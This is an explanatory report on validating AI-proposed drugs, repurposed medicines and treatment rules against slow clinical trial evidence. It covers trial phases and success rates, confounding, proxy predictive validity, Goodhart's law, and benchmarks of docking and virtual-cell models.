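# Validating AI-proposed biomedical interventions against slow clinical evidence

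## How an AI proposal becomes a clinical answer

Biomedical researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify proteins that a drug might act on, design drugs, find new uses for medicines already on sale, and work out which patient should receive what dose. An AI-proposed intervention is a drug, a new use of a drug, or a treatment rule that an AI system played a substantial part in selecting or designing. Validation means finding out whether such an intervention helps patients.

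A trained model can score thousands of candidate molecules in a day, but a confirmatory trial of a single candidate takes years, and some effects, such as a cancer that a drug causes, may take decades to appear. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a bottleneck in which the cost of producing one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physically testing it is likely to stay the same unless someone invests heavily in the means of testing. In medicine, the cost of testing has risen. The paper cites "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years. The median length of clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First-in-Human to Approval*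 (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs and analyses clinical trials.

Developers want to know the clinical ground truth, which is an intervention's effect on outcomes patients care about, such as survival, function and symptoms, as best anyone can measure it. Those outcomes can take ten years to measure, and developers have to make some decisions sooner. They therefore rely on proxies, which are quickly available measures, such as a computer score or a blood test, used in place of the clinical outcome.

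### What an AI system may propose

Most drugs work by acting on a target, usually a protein. An AI system may propose the target, the molecule that acts on it, or both, and these are separate claims. A proposed molecule is right if it reaches the target in a living person and acts on it at a dose people can tolerate. A proposed target is right if acting on it changes the course of the disease; otherwise, even a well-made molecule will fail. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design for cancer, the first human trials chiefly test properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how it moves through the body, whereas later efficacy trials test the hypothesis about the target. Showing that a molecule binds to its target is not enough to establish either claim. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) distinguishes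 the search for a molecule that binds from the search for a drug, which needs other properties as well.

The second kind of proposal is a new use for an existing drug. Doctors already know a good deal about the drug's safety at its usual dose and in its usual patients, so early human trials can often be shortened or skipped. Safety may need to be tested again if the dose is different or the patients are frailer. The proposal is right if the drug improves outcomes in the new disease, regardless of how well it worked in the old one.

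A treatment rule is a procedure that takes in facts about a patient and returns a decision, such as how much fluid to give someone with a severe infection in the next four hours. The drugs it uses may all have been shown to work long ago. The rule itself is right if patients treated according to it do better, on average, than patients whose doctors decide as usual. Its benefit equals the share of patients for whom the rule and the doctor disagree, multiplied by the average gain among those patients. If a rule changes the decision for one patient in ten and raises survival among them by five percentage points, it raises overall survival by half a percentage point, which is very hard to detect. A drug treatment can also include decisions about individual patients. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a late-stage cancer trial by Moderna and Merck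 in which AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient.

The most common AI proposal today is a molecule. In *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, Roland (2026) looked at programmes run by smaller drug companies and found that the largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, only a handful did both, and another small portion used it to choose the disease or the subset of patients.

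This variety is why the label "AI-discovered" is disputed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that AI may have contributed to one step or to all of them, and that there is no agreed threshold for using the label. Charlotte Deane, an Oxford bioinformatician quoted by Human Progress, points out that every example so far has involved a great deal of human work. The maker of rentosertib, a leading candidate for treating scarring of the lungs, credits AI with both the drug's target and its chemical structure. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* observes that the patents name only people, but US law restricts inventorship to humans, so the patents do not settle how much the AI did. Zasocitinib, another leading candidate, is a psoriasis pill now awaiting a regulator's decision. It was discovered using physics-based simulation combined with machine learning, and the research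 head of the company that discovered it has declined the title of "first AI-approved drug".

The dispute matters in practice because the label determines which drugs are included in a success rate. If an analyst counts every programme whose sponsor mentions AI, readers will learn little about AI from the result. Roland's analysis included only programmes with verified AI involvement, which left a small sample. The step the AI performed also matters. A successful drug against a well-understood target is evidence that the software designs good molecules, but not that it can find good targets.

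### The treatment effect, randomisation and confounding

All three kinds of proposal are claims about a treatment effect, which is the difference between what happens to patients with the treatment and what would have happened to the same patients without it. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is that patient's outcome without it, the effect for that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe this effect, because a patient either receives the treatment at a given moment or does not, so only one of the two outcomes occurs. Comparing the patient before and after treatment does not solve the problem, because many illnesses fluctuate, people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

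A randomised controlled trial can estimate a treatment's average effect. It assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups differ systematically only in treatment. The average outcome in the untreated group then estimates what the treated group's average would have been without treatment, and the difference between the two averages estimates the effect. Random assignment balances the characteristics that researchers measured as well as those they did not measure or have never thought of, and no other method of comparison does this.

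Without randomisation, the danger is confounding, a misleading association that arises when something affects both who receives treatment and how they fare. For example, suppose a drug does nothing. Within a year, 10% of patients with mild disease and 40% of those with severe disease die. Doctors give the drug mainly to severe cases, so 80% of treated patients have severe disease, compared with 20% of untreated patients. As a result, 34% of treated patients die and 16% of untreated patients do, so the useless drug appears to double the risk of dying. If doctors had preferred to treat mild cases, the same drug would appear to save lives. If they had assigned treatment by coin flip, about half of each group would have had severe disease and about 25% of each would have died, correctly showing no effect.

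An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct for severity by comparing patients who were similarly ill. The correction fails if severity is missing from the records or poorly recorded. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot validate their hypotheses on stored health records instead of running experiments. They argue that such records establish correlations and cannot reliably predict what happens under new conditions without further restrictive assumptions. They recommend using records to discard weak hypotheses before paying for experiments, but this is of limited use for a newly designed molecule because no patient has taken it.

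### From the first dose to life on the market

A new molecule first goes through tests in cells and animals, which take 2 to 6.5 years according to Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. In the United States, the developer then sends the results and a plan for human studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Three phases of trials follow. The trial sizes and durations below come from FDA's *Step 3*, and the success rates, which cover 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Each rate is the share of programmes that went on to the next stage.

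Phase 1 establishes what dose people can tolerate, what the immediate side effects are and how the drug behaves in the body. It usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. About 47% of programmes move on to Phase 2. That rate depends on company policy as well as on the drugs. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which draws on the same data, reports that the rate fell from more than 75% in 2006–2008 to less than 40% now. It fell partly because companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase 1, look for early signs of efficacy and stop sooner when they find none.

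Phase 2 trials look for those signs in earnest. They enrol up to several hundred patients with the disease and last from several months to two years. 28% of programmes continue, the lowest rate of any stage. The trials are generally too small to show that a drug benefits patients, so a pass means only that the drug merits a larger trial.

In Phase 3, the confirmatory stage, typically 300 to 3,000 patients receive either the new drug or a comparator (a placebo or an existing treatment) for one to four years. About 55% of programmes succeed. The developer then applies for approval, and the regulator examines the whole file. About 92% of applications are approved. The FDA's priority review takes about half a year. For example, the agency began its priority review of zasocitinib in September 2026, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March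 2027 as the decision date.

Multiplying the four rates (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92) gives 6.7%, or about one programme in fifteen. The figure varies by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory ones. It also depends on the counting method. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) warn that the older industry benchmark of 10% rests partly on biased phase-to-phase calculations. *Six decades of evidence* puts the failure rate since the 1960s between roughly 80% and 91%, with biological factors behind about 77% of the failures for which developers gave a reason. Anyone assessing an AI-proposed drug at the start of Phase 1 should therefore start by expecting it to fail.

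After approval, researchers look for harms that the trials were too small or too short to reveal. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, for example, has about a three in four chance of not appearing among 3,000 trial participants. Phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients, and post-market surveillance monitors harms and benefits in everyone else who takes the drug. This stage has no fixed end and no success rate, but a regulator may add warnings or withdraw the drug.

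The trials themselves do not account for the whole ten years. Merck Manuals gives typical lengths of 1.5, 2 and 3.5 years for the three phases, which add up to seven. Much of the remainder lies between trials, while companies analyse results, raise money and prepare the next study. An IQVIA executive, writing in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), reports that total clinical development lengthened from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, and that the time needed to enrol patients grew from 14.9 to 16.3 months. With laboratory work included, the path from idea to approval can take up to 15 years, a figure that Bilodeau (2026) gives in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

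The table lists these stages alongside the other kinds of evidence. The times for computer work, genetic studies and patient records are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Kind of evidence | Usual time to a result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, computer score or AI forecast | Minutes to days | A prediction, with no new observation of patients |
| Genetic studies in existing databases | Days to months | The likely effect of altering a target |
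| Existing patient records | Weeks to months, after years of ordinary use | Outcomes of treatments already in use |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2–6.5 years | Toxicity and activity outside humans |
| Phase 1 | Several months | Tolerable dose and immediate side effects |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | First signs of efficacy |
| Phase 3 | 1–4 years | Average benefit and common harms |
| Regulatory review | About 6 months on the priority track | The evidence as a whole |
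| Surveillance after approval | Years, with no fixed end | Rare harms and use in ordinary practice |
| Long-term follow-up | Decades | Late harms and lasting benefits |

### The limits of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answer against which a developer checks a model's output, such as the true label of a photograph. A clinical trial provides only an average result, and very different effects on individual patients can produce the same average. If a drug raises survival from 70% to 75%, it may have saved five patients in every hundred and harmed nobody, or it may have saved fifteen and killed ten. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the trial, because they never see the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. Splitting the patients into subgroups helps a little, but smaller groups give less certain results. Tomašev and colleagues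 expect AI to make this problem worse, because the more narrowly a treatment is tailored, the fewer patients are eligible for its trial and the longer recruitment takes.

The average effect measured in a trial is also specific to the people who enrolled. Trials commonly exclude patients who are very old, pregnant or ill with several diseases, and some communities are much less likely than others to take part. Randomisation guarantees a fair comparison among those who enrolled, but applying the result to other patients requires a separate judgement. So does applying it to a different comparator, since a drug that beats a placebo may be no better than the treatment patients already have.

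Another limit is the length of treatment, because the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib treats patients for one year, but they will have the disease for the rest of their lives.

Finally, every estimate carries statistical error. Suppose that 40% of 300 treated patients improve, against 30% of 300 patients on placebo. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points to about 18. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. The drug might be barely worth taking or very effective. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many patients.

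## Theory: what happens when candidates are chosen by a fast proxy

Developers can test only a few candidates in patients, so they use a proxy to decide which ones. They can improve the choice by scoring more candidates, which AI makes easier, or by finding a proxy that tracks patients' outcomes more closely. Scannell and Bosley (2016) compared the two approaches in *When Quality Beats Quantity* and concluded that when good candidates are rare, a small improvement in the proxy can matter more than a tenfold or hundredfold increase in the number of candidates.

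They judge a proxy by its predictive validity, the correlation (ρ) across candidates between results on the proxy and results in patients. A correlation of 0 means the proxy is no better than choosing candidates at random, and a correlation of 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

### The selection formula

Suppose a developer scores N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The score X and the true benefit T are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. In Scannell and Bosley's basic model, X and T are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and their relation is linear. Then T = ρX + e, where ρ is the correlation between X and T, and e is the part of the benefit that the score does not capture. Choosing the highest X does not affect e, which averages zero. The expected true benefit of the chosen candidate is therefore ρ times the expected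 highest score among N random draws from a standard bell curve.

That highest score rises very slowly as N grows, because extreme values become rare so quickly.

| Candidates scored | ρ | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3.24 | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4.38 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 4.86 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Scoring a hundred times as many candidates raises the winner's expected true value by 0.45 standard deviations. Raising ρ, the correlation between the proxy and the true value, from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it by 0.64 standard deviations with no extra candidates. A developer with the weaker proxy would have to score a million candidates to do as well.

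A developer usually wants to know whether the chosen candidate will work in patients. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, calculated the probability of this for a pool in which one candidate in 1,000 would work. With 10,000 candidates and a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the chosen candidate works about 5% of the time. Raising ρ to 0.5 doubles that to 10%, about the same gain as scoring forty times as many candidates. Yet few scientists would notice such a difference between two laboratory models. Even telling a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence takes hundreds of candidates with known results in patients.

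The history of antibiotics roughly illustrates this. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested at most a few hundred dyes in infected mice and found the first sulphonamide drug. Around the turn of the century GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins, and none produced a broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. If we assume, for illustration, that ρ was 0.8 for the mice and 0.2 for the protein screens, the formula puts the best of 200 compounds at 2.2 standard deviations and the best of ten million at only 1.1. Such a gap is biologically plausible, because a compound that binds an isolated protein may never get inside a living bacterium, whereas one that cures a mouse must have done so. Domagk's first successful dye also had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because it became active only after the body had broken it down. Scannell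 and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the failed screens, including compound collections poorly suited to antibiotics and the harder aim of killing many kinds of bacteria with one drug.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that something similar happened across the industry. Once a good disease model has led to good drugs, there is little reason to keep using it, so research moves on to diseases whose models are poor. The average ρ of the models in use would fall over time, which could help explain why Eroom's law held even as laboratory tools improved greatly. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has tracked ρ over the decades.

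### The winner's curse

The table also shows that the winner's score overstates its merit. With 1,000 candidates and a ρ of 0.4, the winner scores 3.24 on average but has an expected true value of 1.30. A candidate reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because errors raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. The gap between score and true value grows with the size of the search, from 1.94 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates to 2.63 with 100,000.

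If ρ is known, multiplying the score by it corrects for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this kind of error as the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) provides the correction. The correction lowers expectations, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a candidate that scores 3 on a proxy with a ρ of 0.3 has an expected true value of 0.9, so it should rank below one that scores 2 on a proxy with a ρ of 0.6, whose expected true value is 1.2.

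If a developer skips the correction and believes an effect is twice its real size, they will plan a trial with a quarter of the patients it needs, and may then abandon a drug that works.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes joint normality, a fixed ρ and independent candidates. Independence fails when an AI system produces thousands of close variants of one molecule. These variants share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the effective number of candidates is far smaller than the number produced.

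Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and mostly got similar results. Rare but extreme errors, however, can overturn the conclusion. Suppose that one molecule in 10,000 interferes with the measuring equipment and scores 6 whatever its real effect. These molecules are so rare that ρ falls only from 0.400 to 0.399. Among 1,000 candidates there is a 10% chance that at least one is present, so the winner's expected true value drops only from 1.30 to 1.17. Among 100,000 candidates there will be about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win, so the larger search makes a worse choice, with an expected true value of zero.

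El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a general result of this kind, in which the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak case, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong case, in which it does harm. The interfering molecules above are an example of the weak case, but would be an example of the strong one if they were also toxic.

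The assumption that ρ is fixed is also doubtful, because every proxy predicts well only under a limited range of conditions, which Scannell and colleagues call its domain of validity. For decades, cancer researchers screened drugs on fast-growing cells. The drugs they found worked well against childhood leukaemias and other fast-growing cancers, but did little for most patients with advanced cancer. A correlation calculated on leukaemia drugs would have looked excellent but misled anyone working on slow-growing colon tumours. A model trained on known drugs carries the same risk when it scores a molecule unlike any of them.

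### Optimisation and Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this happens. The mildest is the winner's curse, which they call regressional Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as with the slow-growing tumours.

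Extremal failures are a particular danger when software designs candidates instead of picking them from a list. A design program alters a molecule thousands of times, keeping each change that raises its score, whether the change improves the drug or exploits a flaw in the scoring model. Suppose the model slightly overrates large, greasy molecules. This error does limited damage in a fixed library, because the library contains only so many such molecules and chemists chose its contents for other reasons. A design program will keep adding greasy groups until it reaches molecules that no chemist would have made and on which nobody has checked the scoring model. The value of ρ measured on the library therefore reveals little about how the model performs on the molecules the program designs.

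Chemists ran into this problem long before AI. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview by Lubroth, Scannell recalls that early target-based programmes first optimised how strongly a compound bound its target, and often produced compounds so poor in other respects that later work could not fix them. The chemists who developed the first modern drugs against stomach acid in the 1970s optimised some compounds in live animals. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but it measured potency, the drug's passage through the body and side effects together, so the chemists could see when a gain in one came with a loss in another.

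Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Fever rises with the severity of an infection, but a pill that lowers the fever does not kill the bacteria. Surrogate endpoints in trials carry the same risk. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people game the measure. Scannell says specialists rarely admit that their field's disease models are poor, because they fear that managers will cut their programmes. He adds that, on a cynical view, an exciting false positive helps an academic career more than a boring true negative.

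### How much to believe a positive study

A study then tests whether the chosen candidate works. The probability that a positive result is correct depends on the share of tested candidates that are effective. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidates are effective, which is close to the one in fifteen programmes that go from Phase 1 to approval. If the study has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, 40 of the 50 effective drugs pass. If it has a 5% false-positive rate, 47.5 of the 950 ineffective drugs also pass by chance, on average. Only 40 of the 87.5 positive results, or about 46%, are therefore real.

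If half the candidates are effective, testing yields 400 real positives and 25 false ones, so 94% of the positives are real. If only one candidate in 1,000 is effective, a positive result from the same study has less than a 2% chance of being real. A good proxy cannot prove that a drug works, but it is valuable because it raises the share of effective drugs among those tested, which makes each positive result more believable. If AI sends ten times as many candidates into studies without raising that share, it also produces ten times as many false positives.

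Scannell and Bosley write the same calculation in odds. The odds after a positive result equal the initial odds that a candidate is good, multiplied by the true-positive rate and divided by the false-positive rate. In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a positive result multiplies them by 16 (80% divided by 5%). A second positive study multiplies them by 16 again, raising the probability to 93% if the two studies err independently.

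Preclinical tests often do not provide independent evidence. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a single test that correlated at 0.9 with patients' outcomes needed 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two tests in a row, each correlating at 0.7 with patients' outcomes and with each other, needed 33, and three at 0.6 needed 70. The single test also let through a smaller share of bad candidates. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts patients' outcomes poorly. Agreement between two laboratory models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

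### Learning from late results

A developer could in principle use each clinical result to improve the proxy, but those results arrive slowly. Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI advances quickly where feedback is fast, accurate and cheap. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) reports that she compares drug development with programming, where a compiler checks code immediately. Drug development has no equivalent check, and more computing power cannot make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

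The most obvious problem with delay is that it leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. A model that learns from a weekly laboratory test can go through about 520 rounds of prediction and correction in the ten years that one drug spends in clinical development. Running many drugs in parallel gives more results per round, but a programme that starts today cannot use results that arrive in 2036. By then the developer will have replaced the model being tested.

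It is also hard to learn why a drug failed. The target may have been wrong, too little of the drug may have reached the tissue, or the trial may have been badly designed. Developers cannot tell from a single negative result which of many earlier decisions to change, and Scannell and colleagues add that many projects end for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Developers also do not find out about the good drugs they rejected, because those never enter a trial. They can rarely measure ρ directly because they see results in patients only for candidates that scored well on the proxy.

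Developers have few clinical results to learn from, so they train their models on whatever they can measure soonest. Public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. Shaywitz describes an analysis he co-wrote, led by Andreas Bender, which found that raising success rates around Phase 2 would improve productivity most. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind, where data are plentiful. A better proxy for the later stages would help, but before relying on one, researchers must collect both the early measurement and the eventual clinical outcome, which takes years.

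### The case for a weak proxy

A weak proxy can still be useful for choosing which candidates to test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates and can afford a reliable test on 50 of them. If the developer picks the 50 at random, the best candidate has a 5% chance of being included. Picking the 50 with the highest scores on a proxy with a ρ of 0.4 raises that chance to about 35%. The reliable test then removes most of the false positives, which cost money to test but do not reach patients as approved treatments. This is the strongest argument for using AI scores early in drug discovery, and it holds even if the scores are not very accurate.

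The argument requires the proxy to be cheap. Scannell and colleagues criticise companies that spend heavily on poorly predictive animal tests of cancer drugs, since regulators allow early cancer trials with relatively little such evidence. They argue that a developer that cannot improve a decision should make it as cheaply as possible. A fast proxy can also be a good one. In 1999 researchers created a shortened form of the hepatitis C virus's genetic material that copies itself in cultured cells. It left out the virus's structural proteins but kept the machinery of replication, which the drugs had to stop. Companies could screen large numbers of compounds against it, and it was critical to developing the drugs that transformed treatment of the disease.

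Averaging several weak proxies can also produce a stronger one if they fail for different reasons. Four proxies that each have a ρ of 0.4, with unrelated errors, give an average score with a ρ of about 0.66. If they share most of their errors and correlate with one another at 0.8, the average reaches only 0.43. Scannell calls unrelated errors "uncorrelated wrongness" and gives them as his reason for co-founding a company around compounds that had protected nerve cells in 12 studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different injuries. He has a financial interest in that example, and agreement among the animal studies does not rule out a flaw common to all of them.

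The errors must also be unbiased, meaning they do not systematically favour one kind of candidate. Otherwise the 50 finalists may all share the same defect, and the reliable test will reject every one. A developer can look for bias by using the proxy to score drugs whose effects in patients are already known, then checking where the scores are wrong. This is practical, though often expensive, in diseases for which many drugs have reached human trials. It is least informative for new targets and unfamiliar kinds of molecule, which have few known results to check against.

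## Tests inside simulated biology

The fastest proxies are in silico tests, which run entirely on a computer. Docking programs score how well a molecule fits a protein. Virtual cell models predict how a cell responds to a disturbance. Simulated populations consist of artificial patients, and a programmer chooses the causes of their disease.

| Level | What the computer scores | What the score leaves out |
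|---|---|---|
| Molecule and protein | The fit between the two and the estimated strength of binding | Whether the molecule reaches the protein in the body, what else it binds, and whether the protein matters in the disease |
| Cell | The change in each gene's activity after an intervention | Other tissues, the immune system, and effects that appear after the experiment ends |
| Simulated population | Whether an analyst finds the causes of a disease | Any cause or complication that the authors did not write in |

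### Binding a molecule to a protein

A docking program tries many positions of a molecule, called poses, in a pocket of a protein and estimates the binding energy of each. More negative energies mean tighter binding. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) treats estimates below −10 kilocalories per mole as very strong binding and estimates above −5 as weak or unlikely binding.

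Many generative chemistry models learn from such scores. The model proposes molecules, receives their scores as a reward, and learns to propose more like the highest-scoring ones. This loop usually includes no laboratory tests. *BoKDiff* (2025), for example, describes laboratory validation of new molecules as "infeasible" and relies on computed scores for docking, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Good results by this standard show only that the model can raise the scores it was trained on.

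A generator can raise its docking score at the expense of other properties a drug needs. In *Pharmacophore-Guided Generative Design of Novel Drug-Like Molecules* (2025), a baseline generator achieved better docking scores than versions whose reward also favoured structural variety and the arrangement of chemical features that lets known molecules bind. Those versions produced molecules that scored better on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. *Bridging the phenotype-target gap for molecular generation via multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2025) instead multiplies the docking score by the drug-likeness score, so that a molecule must do reasonably well on both. But drug-likeness is also a computed proxy, and *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) calls property predictors in general "inherently inaccurate with high uncertainty".

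The evidence on exploitation is mixed. *PMO-Dock* (2026) tested whether generators exploit docking rewards, and manual inspection of their molecules found no unrealistic structures, but inspection cannot show whether a molecule binds. The study also found that docking the same molecule to the same protein twice can give different scores, so a single run may miss binding that a second run would find. This matters most when the reward is for binding one protein and avoiding another, because missed binding to the second protein increases the reward. The study therefore used three runs for such tasks.

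AI docking models also produced physically implausible poses. The usual test counts a pose as correct if its atoms lie, on average, within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their positions in an experimentally determined structure. *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026) explains that a pose can pass this test even if the molecule is badly distorted. A program called PoseBusters checks for such errors, including impossible chemistry, faulty internal geometry and clashes with the protein. According to a summary of earlier work in *PocketVina Enables Scalable and Highly Accurate Physically Valid Docking through Multi-Pocket Conditioning* (2025), deep-learning methods were no better than traditional ones at producing plausible poses, and all became much less accurate on proteins unlike those in their training data.

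Newer models, which predict the shapes of the protein and the molecule together, have largely fixed the distortions. *Pearl* (2025), written by the developers of one such model, reports that the model placed the molecule correctly in 85.9% of cases on one benchmark, and that validity checks lowered this by only 0.7 percentage points. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model, reached 74.4% with the checks applied. These figures count a case as a success if the best of five poses is correct, but a chemist working on a new target does not know which of the five is best.

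*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) says that knowing which predictions to trust "remains a central challenge". The models give confidence scores, but *Pyrite* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks have found these scores to be of limited use for ranking varied poses. *Structural Agreement* proposes checking whether predicted structures agree with one another. However, models trained on the same public structures may share mistakes, which would make their agreement weak evidence of accuracy.

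### Predicting how a cell responds

In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers reduce the activity of one gene at a time in many cells and measure the activity of the other genes in each cell. A virtual cell model is designed to predict the result. Since many drugs work by blocking a protein, turning down the gene for that protein is a rough stand-in for giving the drug.

A model of how cells respond to an intervention can score well without predicting any response. Most genes barely change in any one experiment, so the profile of an undisturbed cell correlates closely with the true result. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scored the predicted changes instead, and on a large public dataset a trivial linear model beat every deep-learning variant tested.

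Other comparisons have reached similar results. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a study by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders in which a linear model matched or outperformed deep-learning models, including foundation models, which are first trained on very large general datasets. When researchers disturb two genes at once, the simplest forecast of the combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) describes a benchmark on which all seven deep-learning models had larger errors than this sum. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) also found that deep-learning models did not beat additive baselines on combined disturbances.

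Defenders of the deep models reply that the metrics are poorly calibrated, and this objection has some merit. In *STRAND* (2026), the new model did better than chance at telling the effects of different genes apart, but a linear baseline did not. Two other papers report deep models that beat the tested baselines: *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) and *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025).

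But in each of these cases, the people who built the model also ran the comparison. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including the large perturbation model from the last of those papers, on six datasets. A random forest supplied with a catalogue of known gene functions did best overall. Random forests are an older technique that averages many decision trees. Another random forest, which used a foundation model's description of each gene, came second, so what such models learn can still be useful. The team ran every method at its default settings, which may have held back the more complex models.

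Panagopoulos and colleagues also found an error in a common scoring method. Many models predict one average profile for each disturbed gene, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 undisturbed cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times too large. Across 621 million combinations of a disturbance and a gene, 67% counted as significant, including some with tiny effects. On one metric, increasing the number of genes scored changed which method won in 87% of comparisons.

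### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has run two public competitions to measure progress. In the first, more than 1,200 teams predicted how human stem cells would respond when researchers turned down particular genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines" across all metrics.

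The competition also became an example of Goodhart's law. One of its three metrics measured average error across all genes. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on this metric, but the rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. Another metric measured whether each prediction lay closest to its own true result, and teams could raise their score by making all their predicted changes larger. One team analysed this effect in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025), used it in its own entry and took third place. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models. Arc Institute replied that teams still needed real biological signal to finish near the top. Even so, a simple regression model first described in 1970 led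 the table for a time and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

Arc used six metrics for the second competition because a narrow scoring system "invites optimization against the metric" (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The task was also harder, because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell types they had seen only in an undisturbed state. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the experiment.

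The winner scored 0.44 and the runner-up 0.33, according to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) by DeepTech深科技, a Chinese technology outlet. The median on the practice leaderboard was 0.07. All the leading teams whose methods are known started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results. They could do this because public data from one widely used leukaemia cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The winner, Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, credits its own atlas of such experiments. The runner-up, a team of two independent researchers, combined 222 public datasets.

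Arc's analysis of the leading entries, reported by DeepTech深科技, shows that the models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how they differ. When researchers turned down the same gene in two kinds of cell, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Drug developers need to know how cells differ because a treatment should change diseased cells while leaving healthy ones alone. The models also predicted too many effects. A real disturbance typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, while the winning model predicted about 500.

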